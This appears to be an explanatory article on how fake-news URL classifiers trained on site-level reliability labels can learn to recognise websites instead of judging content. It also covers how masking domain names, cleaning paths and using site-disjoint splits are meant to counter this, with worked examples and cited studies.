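# Why fake-news URL classifiers can learn the website instead of the content, and how masking site names is meant to prevent it

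## What a fake-news URL classifier does and where its labels come from

A fake-news URL classifier is a program that takes a link to a news item and predicts whether the item is unreliable. A platform might use the prediction to put a warning beside a post or to show human moderators what to check first. Researchers often use "fake news", "misinformation" and "unreliable news" to mean much the same thing. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) prefer "unreliable" in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* because they do not try to identify an author's intent.

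These programs score well in published research. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection, and about 70% of those that reported performance figures gave an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Yet they also observe that online services still rely mostly on user reports and human moderators. One reason for this gap between reported accuracy and actual use is that most large datasets give every article the rating of its website, so a model can score well by recognising the website. Masking is meant to prevent this by replacing the text that identifies the site with a neutral placeholder before training and testing.

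### From a link to a score

*Breaking the News*, a study of online headlines, gives a real New York Times address that shows how much a link can contain (the dots stand for four more words):

`www.nytimes.com/2014/03/29/sports/ncaabasketball/once-again-izzo-[...].html`

The domain name, nytimes.com, identifies the site. The "www" in front of it is the subdomain, which an owner can use to divide a site into parts. The path follows the domain name and here contains a date, a section, a subsection and most of a headline. Some addresses, though not this one, continue with a question mark and a query, such as `?ref=newsletter`, which passes extra information to the server. *Breaking the News* (2015) used the path to sort articles by topic without opening them.

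In this literature, "domain" often means a subject area such as health or politics rather than a website, as it does in the title of *Unsupervised Domain-agnostic Fake News Detection using Multi-modal Weak Signals* (2023). A "cross-domain" test may therefore involve new topics but the same websites.

A classifier first puts the address into a standard form. For *CRED-1*, an open list of low-credibility sites, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) convert addresses to lower case and remove the "www." and any trailing slash, so that two spellings of one domain name match. The program may then check that the link leads to an article. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), which collects news images and does not judge reliability, identifies CNN articles by a date in the path and BBC articles by `/news/articles/`, and excludes paths with `/video/` or `/tag/`.

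Some links can be classified without a trained model. To separate news from other links, *Unsupervised Domain-agnostic Fake News Detection* first looks up the outlet in a list and uses a classifier only for unlisted outlets. When the classifier is at least 95% confident, the program adds the outlet to the list. A reliability checker can work the same way, and Loth and colleagues designed their list for browser extensions. But they warn that a site's absence from the list means "unknown", not "reliable". A trained model is useful for these sites because a lookup can't rate them.

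When a link does go to a model, the program usually downloads the page, extracts the headline and body from the HTML, and turns the text into numbers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) used a simple method with up to 50,000 words and two-word phrases. Each term in an article gets a value that rises with its frequency there and falls with the number of other articles that contain it. Training gives each term a weight. To score a new article, the program multiplies each term's value by its weight and adds up the results. In the version called logistic regression, it then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and an article that scores above 0.5 usually counts as fake.

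Many newer systems replace the weighted sum with a transformer, a neural network that takes in a sequence of words and word fragments called tokens. These models have a limit on input length. Zhou and colleagues cut theirs at 512 tokens, so the end of a long article never reaches the model.

### Address, page or whole site

Some classifiers use a page's URL without downloading the page. *Detection of fake news on CoViD-19 on Web Search Engines* (2021) lists 24 features for such classifiers. Some count special characters, some record whether a particular word or a digit occurs, and others describe the domain name or its host. These classifiers are fast, but some of their features, such as the age of the domain name, describe the site rather than the page.

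Page-based classifiers use the headline, the body or both, and most of the experiments in later sections concern these models. Other classifiers combine the URL with text from the page. *What's happening in your neighborhood?* (2023), which detects local news, removes the domain name and any numbers from the URL, splits the rest at its slashes, and adds the pieces to the title, a summary and topic words.

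Other models rate whole sites. *FNDaaS* (2022) uses registration records, network behaviour and page structure, but no article text. It reports that the domains of fake-news sites had a median lifetime of zero days. Loth and colleagues found a median age of 14 years among the low-credibility domains whose registration dates they could get, and concluded that age is a weak signal. The usefulness of a feature like this evidently depends a good deal on which unreliable sites a team starts with.

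Site raters can also use the combined text of a site's articles. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) joined the scraped articles of each site into one document and gave the first 512 tokens to a transformer. The transformer identified 39 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test set. A model that also used data on how users share links to the sites identified 101.

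A site rater only needs to learn about the site. An article classifier is supposed to judge individual articles, which is harder. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) argue in *Yesterday's News* that article-level decisions become necessary when a publisher is unknown, ambiguous or changing, because past experience of the publisher is then little help.

### Why the labels belong to sites

A classifier learns from examples that have already been labeled. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish three levels at which experts assign these labels. A claim label is a verdict on one statement. An article-level label is a verdict on one article, after someone has checked it. A site-level label is a rating of a publisher based on its record, which dataset builders then copy to each of its articles.

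Datasets whose items are checked individually are much smaller than those labelled by site, because checking takes more work. *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019) describes LIAR, which has 12,800 fact-checked statements, and a BuzzFeed collection of 1,627 articles checked by five journalists. FakeNewsCorpus, which takes its labels from a list of rated sites, has nearly 10 million articles.

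There are few fact-checking organisations. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) drew responses from 141, which it puts at 77.5% of the outlets in its network, so the full network has only about 180. Loth and colleagues searched Google's index of fact-checks for all 2,672 domains on their list and found at least one checked claim for just 67 of them. Fact-checkers also concentrate on stories that are already popular, as Nørregaard and colleagues point out, and by the time there are enough verdicts to train a model, the news has changed. A site-level label, by contrast, is available as soon as an already rated site publishes an article. Nørregaard and colleagues use the term "distant supervision" for labelling an article with its site's rating.

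The ratings come from a small number of lists. In the datasets described here, researchers most often use Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources. MBFC had reviewed 10,808 sources as of July 2026, of which 9,850 were live, according to its *About This Data* page. Its score for factual reporting is based 40% on failed fact-checks, 25% on sourcing, 25% on transparency, and 10% on one-sidedness or omission.

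NewsGuard, a company that sells its ratings, employs journalists to do similar work. An analyst examines the site and drafts a rating, asks the publisher for comment on likely failures, and passes the draft to editors. About five journalists and editors work on each site, according to NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026). The company says on its *News Reliability Ratings* page that it covers more than 35,000 sources, including television channels and podcasts. In guidance for teachers, Microsoft notes the limitation that NewsGuard "rates entire sites, not each specific article".

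NewsGuard's scoring rules show how indirect such a label is. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site passes or fails nine criteria worth a total of 100 points, and a score below 60 makes it "unreliable". Publishing no significant amount of false content is worth 22 points, so a site that failed only that criterion would score 78, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible". Such a site would probably also lose the 18 points for responsible reporting, but the resulting score of 60 would still not make it "unreliable". A site could also meet the false-content criterion and still score only 57, if it failed the criteria on responsible reporting, corrections and the separation of news from opinion. The label a dataset builder copies onto an article is therefore a judgement of the newsroom's habits, and even a low-rated site publishes accurate articles.

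### How researchers built NELA-GT and ISOT

Much of the research on site-level labels uses NELA-GT, a series of yearly news collections. For the 2018 edition, Nørregaard and colleagues started with 92 outlets from an earlier collection. They then searched Google for headlines they already had and added outlets that appeared in the first ten pages of results. Twice a day from February to November, a program checked each outlet's RSS feed, a machine-readable list of its new items, and saved the articles. It collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets. Of these outlets, 154 were rated by at least one of eight organisations, including NewsGuard, MBFC and the American fact-checker PolitiFact.

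Later editions covered more outlets but took their labels from fewer raters. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) added 66 sources but dropped NewsGuard, which had moved behind a paywall. From *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) onwards, the labels come only from MBFC, the most complete and current open list the dataset's compilers knew of. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) contains 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, 337 of them labelled. Each record holds the outlet's name, the headline, the body and the full web address. To avoid republishing copyrighted news, the compilers overwrote 7 of every 100 words in longer articles with "@".

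Nobody rated the individual articles, so each article's label depends on matching it to the right outlet. Verhoeven and colleagues found enough errors in the older editions that they redid the matching using the domain name in each article's URL. They also collected new MBFC ratings and reduced them to two classes. Sites that MBFC lists as questionable, conspiracy-pseudoscience or satire became "unreliable", and all others became "reliable". Their cleaned dataset, misinfo-general, has 4.2 million articles.

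The ISOT corpus, from a research lab at the University of Victoria in Canada, is much smaller and simpler, with 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. The fake articles come from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged, according to *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026). The lab says the real articles come from "different legitimate news sites", but *When Benchmarks Mislead* names Reuters as their source, and Verma also traces them to a single newswire. One news agency therefore represents all reliable journalism in the dataset. ISOT is still among the most popular public datasets for the task.

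### Splits and scores

Researchers train a classifier on one part of the data, the training set, and test what it has learned on a part it has not seen, the test set. They often use a small validation set to adjust settings along the way. Verma and Verhoeven and colleagues both use 70% of the articles for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For the full ISOT corpus, that would be about 31,430, 4,490 and 8,980 articles. A random split assigns each article by chance, so articles from the same site can end up in both the training set and the test set.

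Suppose a test set has 1,000 articles, 100 of them unreliable. A classifier flags 80 articles, and 60 of those really are unreliable.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | (60 + 880) / 1,000 = 0.94 |
| Precision | Share of flagged articles that are unreliable | 60 / 80 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of unreliable articles that the classifier flags | 60 / 100 = 0.60 |
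| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 |

Accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. A program that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time here, but its F1 would be 0 because its recall is 0. F1 can also be misleadingly high. On a test set with 500 reliable and 500 unreliable articles, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, the same as the useful classifier in the table.

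The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is harder to fool, because it uses all four possible outcomes. Write TP and FP for the right and wrong flags, and TN and FN for the articles that the classifier rightly and wrongly left alone:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For the classifier in the table, this gives (60 × 880 − 20 × 40) / 81,388, or about 0.64. Perfect classification scores 1, guessing scores 0, and the program that flags everything also gets 0 by convention. Verhoeven and colleagues report MCC alongside F1 because F1 changes with the proportions of the two classes, which makes it a poor basis for comparing experiments.

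Published scores vary widely between datasets. On a random split of ISOT, before any cleaning, Verma's simple word-weight method reached an F1 of 0.9935. On random splits of misinfo-general, Verhoeven and colleagues' transformer scored an F1 of 0.86 for reliable articles and 0.57 for unreliable ones, with an MCC of 0.46. After cleaning, which included masking, their articles came from 488 publishers.

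## How a label given to a website becomes a shortcut

When dataset builders label every article with its site's rating, the site alone determines the label. A lookup table of sites and their ratings would therefore give the right label for every article from those sites, without using the articles' text.

At least one fake-news dataset took its labels from a list of websites. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018) describes a set of articles labeled by BS Detector, a browser extension that checked the links on a web page against a hand-made list of unreliable domains. Because the labels are the extension's output, a model with a perfect score on this dataset would have reproduced the list. The survey also warns about a collection of 15,500 Facebook posts from 32 pages, 14 about conspiracies and 18 about science. Each post's label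 follows the identity of its page, so a model may learn the characteristics of each publisher rather than those of fake news.

### Four sites and a lookup table

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 articles from each of four sites. Raters consider sites A and B reliable and sites C and D unreliable. Everything on A and B is true, and one fifth of the articles on C and D are false. Nobody has checked the individual articles, so all 2,000 from C and D are labeled "unreliable", including the 1,600 accurate ones.

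| Articles | Number | Label | Lookup table | Perfect judge of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, all true | 2,000 | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| C and D, true | 1,600 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Reliable |
| C and D, false | 400 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Agreement with labels | 4,000 | | 4,000 (100%) | 2,400 (60%) |

With the usual 70/10/20 random split, about 700 articles from each site go into the training set and 200 into the test set. One training article per site is enough to fill in the table, which then gets every test article right. The perfect judge, an imaginary program that flags every false article and no true ones, scores about 60%, so a researcher who compared the two programs by their test scores would pick the table.

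If the two programs are instead scored on whether each article is accurate, their ranking reverses. The judge gets 100% and the table gets 60%, because the table flags 1,600 accurate articles and only one in five of its flags is correct.

Zhou and colleagues give a real example of a reliable article that gets the label "unreliable" from its site. In September 2018 the Daily Mail, which MBFC rated low for factual reporting, reported that the former Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The article was accurate and closely resembled what the BBC published that day.

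The judge's score depends on the assumption that one-fifth of the articles on C and D are false. If that share is *q* instead, the judge agrees with (1 + *q*)/2 of the labels. When *q* = 1, C and D publish nothing true, so the judge also scores 100% and a random split can't distinguish the judge from the table. Verhoeven and colleagues treat copied labels as a source of two biases. A label may be wrong for the article, and a model may infer the publisher and then its label. Only the second bias is present when *q* = 1, because every label is then correct.

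The table has no row for a fifth site, E, so using it to label E's articles would be guesswork. Yet unlisted sites are the ones that need a trained model. A random split hardly tests performance on them, because nearly every test article comes from a site that also appears in the training set. A site-disjoint split puts all of a site's articles in either the training set or the test set, so it measures performance on sites the model was not trained on.

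Unlike the table, a trained classifier has to recognise the site from traces such as a name or a stock phrase. The better it does so, the closer its score can come to the table's. For site E, the table returns "unknown", but the classifier still outputs a score, which may depend on the known sites that E resembles.

### Site signature and article content

Verma puts the argument in mathematical form. An article is a pair (*s*, *c*). The first part, *s*, is the site's signature: the regularities of style, formatting and editing that come from the publisher. The second part, *c*, is the content that bears on whether the article is true. With *y* for the label, Verma's claim about datasets like ISOT is

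$$I(s;y)\Big|_{\text{benchmark}} \gg I(s;y)\Big|_{\text{use}}$$

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is zero when the two things are unrelated. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The inequality means that the signature provides much more information about the label in the benchmark than in the articles a classifier will be used on.

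Half of the articles on the four sites have each label, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about an article's label. Knowing the site removes all of it. Knowing whether the article is true removes only about 0.11 bits, because all articles on A and B are true, and so are most on C and D. The site also gives only about 0.11 bits of information about whether an article is true. So even on the sites in the training set, a signature that completely determines the copied label is a weak guide to whether an article is true, which is what a user of the classifier would want to know. It helps a little, since C and D publish more falsehoods.

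Every article on site C is labeled "unreliable", whether or not it is true. In training, therefore, an article's content adds no information about its label once the site is known.

### Why training settles on the site

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Verma argues that this process doesn't favor *c* over *s*. In the ISOT benchmark, each publisher's articles are either all true or all false, so a rule based on the signature and a rule based on the content achieve the same error, and the data can't determine which one the researchers intended.

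For a dataset like the four-site one, this argument understates the problem. The two rules have equal error only at *q* = 1. When unreliable sites also publish accurate articles, the rule based on truth has the larger error, and training pushes the model away from it. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, and in the four-site example a model with no information has a loss of at least 1 bit per article. A model could reduce this to 0.89 bits if given only whether each article was true, and to zero if given only the site.

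The site also tends to be easier to learn. A model can detect a recurring phrase with a few weights, while checking a claim usually takes evidence from outside the article. Theoretical work on simpler problems suggests that such a difference in difficulty affects what a network learns first:

- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the intended one early in training.
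- *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone. When a simple cue also correlates with the label, a number of examples that would otherwise be enough to learn the intended rule no longer is.

According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a model can classify most examples confidently with the shortcut, the loss on them flattens out and provides little signal for learning anything else. In most datasets, the shortcut gives the wrong answer for some examples, and researchers can give these more weight, but site-level labels leave no such examples.

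More data from the same sites doesn't help. Another 10,000 articles from A, B, C and D would only repeat the same four site-label pairs, and would probably make the sites easier to recognise. Adding new sites makes the table longer and harder to memorise. Verhoeven and colleagues consider a small and homogeneous set of publishers especially risky, because a model then only has to tell a few distinctive sites apart. But all the articles from each new site share one label, so the table still scores 100% on a random split.

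A larger model doesn't solve the problem either, since it can use its extra capacity to recognise sites more precisely. The transformer that Verma trained on ISOT beat the simpler word-weight models on a random split but lost more ranking accuracy when the topics changed. This result covers one architecture on one dataset, and Verma did not search for better training settings. But the general argument doesn't depend on the experiment. If the content adds nothing to the site as a predictor of the label, a larger model can't improve its predictions by using the content.

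### Shortcut learning in other fields

This is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One example in the paper is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

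Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass, and their scheme carries over to news:

| Kind of rule | Example in news | Training set | Random-split test | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Flag any article that contains "the" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted | Memorise the full text of each article | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Recognise the site | Passes | Passes | Fails |
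| Intended | Judge the article | Should pass | Should pass | Should pass |

Site-level labels depart from the scheme in the last row. For Geirhos and colleagues, the intended rule passes the random-split test, and the difficulty is that the shortcut does too. In the four-site example, the intended rule gets 60% on that test. Even testing on sites that weren't in the training data wouldn't fully correct this, because the articles' labels would still be copied from their sites.

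*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more exactly, as one that during training adds information about the target beyond what the core feature carries, but adds none in use. Site identity clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the content alone settles whether an article is true, which is rarely the case for a program that sees only the text. This is one reason people can reasonably disagree about whether a site's reputation should count.

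In one medical dataset, the hospital an X-ray came from was enough to predict pneumonia much better than guessing. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An AUC of 0.861 means that a random X-ray with pneumonia would rank above a random one without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

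A neural network that did use the images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Much of its advantage on the combined set evidently came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for over 99.9% of images. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the pneumonia network scored 0.815, though this figure is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 positive cases.

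Zech and colleagues also varied the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on test data from those hospitals. When one rate was ten times the other, the network scored higher on the test data from those hospitals but not in Indiana. News datasets with site-level labels are a more extreme case because the site completely determines the label, whereas the hospital only changed the odds of pneumonia.

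Misinformation datasets contain shortcuts besides the site. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested features such as emotional tone by reversing their link to the label between training and test data. For instance, most false items might be negative and most true ones positive in the training data, with the opposite pairing in the test data. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter threads about news events, a transformer's accuracy fell from 89.7% with ordinary sampling to 31.0% with the reversed pairing. That is well below chance, as expected from a model that kept applying the old link. The effect varied a good deal, and on some datasets accuracy didn't fall at all.

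### Site leakage and duplicate articles

A related term is leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found that leakage affected 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

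Site leakage occurs when the site determines the label and a model's input contains anything that reveals the site. It fits two of the eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish, including the use of features that a model should not have. An example is a patient's blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure. A domain name is the same kind of feature in a dataset with site-level labels.

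The other is dependence between training and test samples, as when both sets contain images of the same patient. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) describes a finding from health research that a classifier in this situation learns to recognise people rather than their condition. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception when researchers' claims are about data with the same dependence. A team that claimed accuracy only on new articles from the sites in its dataset would therefore avoid this mistake, though a list of those sites and their labels would work just as well as its classifier.

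Ordinary duplication is a separate type in their taxonomy. If the same article is in both the training and the test set, a model can get it right by memorising the text, and deleting one copy removes the advantage. Site leakage helps the model with every article from a known site, even if no two articles share a sentence. In the four-site example, the table would still score 100% if all 4,000 articles were unique.

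Audits in other fields count duplicates and leakage through shared groups separately. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard datasets of time series, such as sensor recordings, and found 17 with identical series in the training and test sets. Another 24 split their subjects wrongly for the task, in one case by putting hand movements from the same five people in both sets. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), duplicates show up as near-perfect matches between the training and test sets. The signs of leakage through a shared group are that the score drops sharply when whole groups are held out and that a model can predict the group from the features.

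Masking hides the site's name from the classifier, and a site-disjoint split keeps sites used in training out of the test set. Neither changes the labels, which are assigned by site, so any trace of the site that survives masking can still help a model during training.

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) analyses radio recordings that researchers cut into segments, giving each segment the label of the whole recording. Its derivation shows that a random split exaggerates a model's ability most when the real task is hard and the recording is easy to identify from a segment. Judging truth from an article's text is hard, and how easily a model can identify the site depends on what the address and the page reveal.

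## How the web address reveals the site

The domain name is the part of a URL that most plainly reveals the site. *Unsupervised Domain-agnostic Fake News Detection using Multi-modal Weak Signals* defines a news item's source as the domain in its URL.

A classifier can easily learn a site's name from its web addresses. A word-weight model that splits the address at its punctuation treats "nytimes" as a separate term. This term occurs in every address from that site and almost nowhere else, so training gives it a large weight toward the site's label. A transformer breaks the name into fragments, but the same fragments appear in the same order each time, so it can learn the name too.

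### What the domain name contains

The host name is the part of an address before the first single slash. In `in.reuters.com`, "in" is the subdomain, "reuters" is the name the owner registered, and "com" is the top-level domain. The subdomain can identify the publisher. *Detection of fake news on CoViD-19 on Web Search Engines* lists an item from `politicalfilm.wordpress.com` among its examples of fake news. Many blogs share wordpress.com, so only "politicalfilm" identifies this one.

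Some parts of the host name are weak clues even for sites that were not in the training data. In the same study, 4.6% of the real items and 0.3% of the fake ones had addresses ending in .gov. Words such as "blogspot" or "wordpress" appeared in the addresses of 4.4% of the fake items and 1.7% of the real ones.

The registered name often contains ordinary words. *Fake News In The Real World* (Giantzaklidis, 2019) split the names of 29 fake-news sites into words and found that most concerned news, politics or a place. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to sort websites into disinformation, authentic news and everything else. The most important of its 33 features was whether the domain name contained a word like "herald" or "tribune". But such words mainly separated news sites, real or fake, from other sites,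 and are much less useful for telling real news sites from fake ones.

Names can also identify a whole group of related sites. *FNDaaS* flagged a cluster of fake-news sites whose names all combined a US state with "catholictribune.com". A model that learned this ending from a few of the sites could recognise the rest, even any missing from its training data.

A fake site can mislead a classifier by imitating a real site's name. For example, `abcnews.com.co` contains the whole name of the real `abcnews.com`, and `ilfattoquotidaino.it` swaps two letters of an Italian newspaper's name. A model that has learned to associate "abcnews" with real news may classify the copy as real too. *Lay it Out* (2019), which rates whole sites, counts the suffixes in a domain name partly to detect such imitations.

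### Path formats

Deleting the domain name doesn't make an address anonymous. Suppose two invented sites report the same council vote:

`www.harborledger.example/2026/03/14/council-approves-bridge-repairs/`

`www.dailybeacon.example/news/article-4471820/council-approves-bridge-repairs.html`

Without the domain names, these become:

`/2026/03/14/council-approves-bridge-repairs/`

`/news/article-4471820/council-approves-bridge-repairs.html`

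The headline words are identical, so only the format now distinguishes the sites. If the Daily Beacon is the only site in the dataset that writes "article-" followed by seven digits, that pattern identifies it as reliably as its name did. The number itself may also help, because publishing software often numbers items in order. Articles from the same week can therefore share their leading digits, and a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set.

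Date folders are less distinctive because many sites use them, including the New York Times, but they can still help a model. Suppose 20 sites in a dataset use date folders, each with the same number of articles, and 18 of those sites are labeled "unreliable". A model that can't tell the 20 sites apart can still classify 90% of their articles correctly by treating date folders as a sign of unreliability.

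A link like this between format and label is plausible, because the publishing software usually sets the format and site operators don't choose their software at random. Giantzaklidis observes that many fake-news sites seem to be run by people with limited technical skills, who tend to choose software that is easy to install, such as WordPress. One of WordPress's standard formats puts year, month and day folders before the headline. In Hounsel and colleagues' model, the site's WordPress plugins and its use of WordPress ranked fourth and sixth among the 33 features.

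Sites under one owner may also share a path format. *Lay it Out* compared the structure of nearly 8,000 homepages and found 2,923 that closely matched at least one other, 201 of which it then removed because their domain names were for sale. The matches included two traditional news sites, columbiatribune.com and morningsun.net. The study did not compare paths, but sites built from one template probably often share a path format. If they do, the format reveals the group a site belongs to, which is enough for a classifier to predict the label if every site in the group has the same one.

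### Redirects, short links, archive copies and tracking tags

The link that someone posts is often not the article's own address. In *Proactive Discovery of Fake News Domains from Real-Time Social Media Feeds*, Chen and Freire (2020) collected links from Twitter, opened each one in an automated Chrome browser that followed every redirect, and saved the final page. They judged the browser more reliable than a simple script because shortened links are common and redirects are unpredictable.

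A short link such as `short.example/x7Kq2` usually hides the site, although some publishers have recognisable short domains, like the New York Times's nyti.ms. Following the link reveals the site's full name, so a program that deletes site names must do so after it follows redirects.

Archive copies move the name to a different place. The address of an archived page often contains the whole original address:

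`archive.example/web/20260314/https://www.dailybeacon.example/news/article-4471820/`

Deleting the domain name from this address removes the archive's name but leaves the Daily Beacon's. Tracking tags in the query can also name the site. For example, a link from a site's newsletter may end with `?utm_source=dailybeacon`.

A careful program would therefore remove the site's name from an address in this order:

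1. Follow any redirects to the final address. If that is an archive copy, extract the original address from it.
2. Delete the entire host name. Deleting only its last two parts would leave "politicalfilm" from the WordPress blog and "abcnews" from `abcnews.com.co`.
3. Delete the query.
4. Search the path for the site's name and aliases, and delete those too.

The format remains after these steps. Replacing punctuation with spaces removes a little of it, but the Daily Beacon's address becomes "news article 4471820 council approves bridge repairs html", which is still easy to recognise. Keeping only the headline words would make the two invented addresses identical, but it would also discard section names, which can indicate what an article is about.

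### Hagar's topic experiment

The most direct test of removing domain names comes from topic classification. In *Topic Classification of News Articles from URLs Alone*, Hagar (2026) wanted a way to sort news by topic when paywalls and scraping restrictions make the text unavailable. The main model was DistilBERT, a transformer derived from BERT with 60% of its parameters. Hagar trained it separately on three datasets: HuffPost articles; News Aggregator, a large English collection; and RecognaSumm, a collection of Brazilian news in Portuguese.

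There were seven kinds of input. Three came from the article: the headline, the headline with its subtitle, and an excerpt. Three came from the address: a cleaned path without the query or special characters, the raw path, and the full address with its domain name. The last combined the full address with the headline and subtitle. Each model trained on 80% of the items, with 10% for validation and 10% for testing. These are DistilBERT's F1 scores for five of the inputs:

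| | HuffPost | News Aggregator | RecognaSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 144,167 | 421,890 | 98,023 |
| Sites | 1 | 10,925 | 14 |
| Topics | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| Cleaned path | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Raw path | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Full address | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Headline and subtitle | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Full address, headline and subtitle | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Adding the domain name to the raw path changed none of the scores at this precision. Only the two datasets other than HuffPost provide evidence about its effect, because every HuffPost item has the same domain name, which can't help a model tell topics apart. Simpler models behaved much the same, with logistic regression's score rising from 0.86 to 0.87 on News Aggregator and from 0.91 to 0.92 on RecognaSumm.

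Hagar had reason to expect a larger effect. The site in.reuters.com supplied 0.9% of News Aggregator, or about 3,800 items, and 79.5% of them had the label "business". A model could have learned to predict "business" whenever the URL contained that name. But this rule would mislabel about 780 items, and the headline words in the path are evidently a better guide.

Hagar also checked whether the classifier had just memorised each site's usual topic, by comparing its accuracy at each site with that of always guessing the site's most common topic. The classifier was more accurate by at least 5 percentage points at 35.1% of sites and less accurate by a similar margin at 8.9%. At the remaining 56%, the two were within about 5 points of each other. The classifier's advantage tended to be larger at sites with more varied topics, with a correlation of 0.63.

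A model that only recognised sites could at best match the guess, so these gains are good evidence that the classifier used the words in the path. The figures for individual sites are rough, though, because News Aggregator's test set has fewer than four items per site on average.

The results for different kinds of path also suggest that the classifiers relied mainly on words. The F1 score was 0.93 for paths organised by date and 0.87 for those with topic words in a clear folder structure, but only 0.41 for paths that were mostly ID numbers. When Hagar removed the dates and retrained the logistic regression models, their F1 fell by only 0.008 on average.

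### Why the result does not carry over to reliability

Hagar's experiment doesn't show that a fake-news classifier can also do without the domain name, or that deleting it solves the problem, because articles from one site vary in topic but all share a site-level reliability label. The name in.reuters.com predicts the topic "business" correctly 79.5% of the time, but it would predict a site-level reliability label correctly every time.

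With site-level labels, the comparison with each site's most common topic would also stop being useful. Always guessing a site's most common label would be the same as using the lookup table, which no classifier can beat. The correlation with topic variety supports the same conclusion, since a site with only one label has no variety.

If a topic classifier scores the same after the site name is deleted, this suggests that the name added nothing to the headline words. A reliability classifier's score could also stay the same because the path format identified the site just as well as the name did. Hagar split the data by item, not by site, so most path formats in the test set would have been familiar from training. Only a split with no sites shared between the training and test sets would show how a classifier handles unfamiliar path formats.

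Hagar reports that the most common section names in News Aggregator were generic ones like "news", "article", "story" and "content". These words reveal nothing about an article's topic, but a classifier could still use them to tell a site that always uses "story" from one that always uses "content".

RecognaSumm may contain an example of this. Its topic labels, which come from the news sites' own metadata, include both "Mundo" (world) and "Internacional". Of the articles in sections called "mundo", 71% had the label "Internacional" and only 15% had "Mundo". The two labels seem to cover much the same subject, so the choice between them may depend largely on the site. Yet DistilBERT scored 0.96 overall from the path alone, and its scores for the seven topics differed by no more than 0.06. This is possibly because the path revealed which site an article came from, but Hagar didn't test this.

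### Fake-news classifiers that use the address

No one seems to have published a fake-news version of Hagar's experiment that scores a classifier on article addresses alone, with and without the domain name. The nearest test is on whole sites. *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018) tried to predict whether factual reporting was low, mixed or high at each of 1,066 sites rated by MBFC. One of its inputs was the site's address alone, including the domain name.

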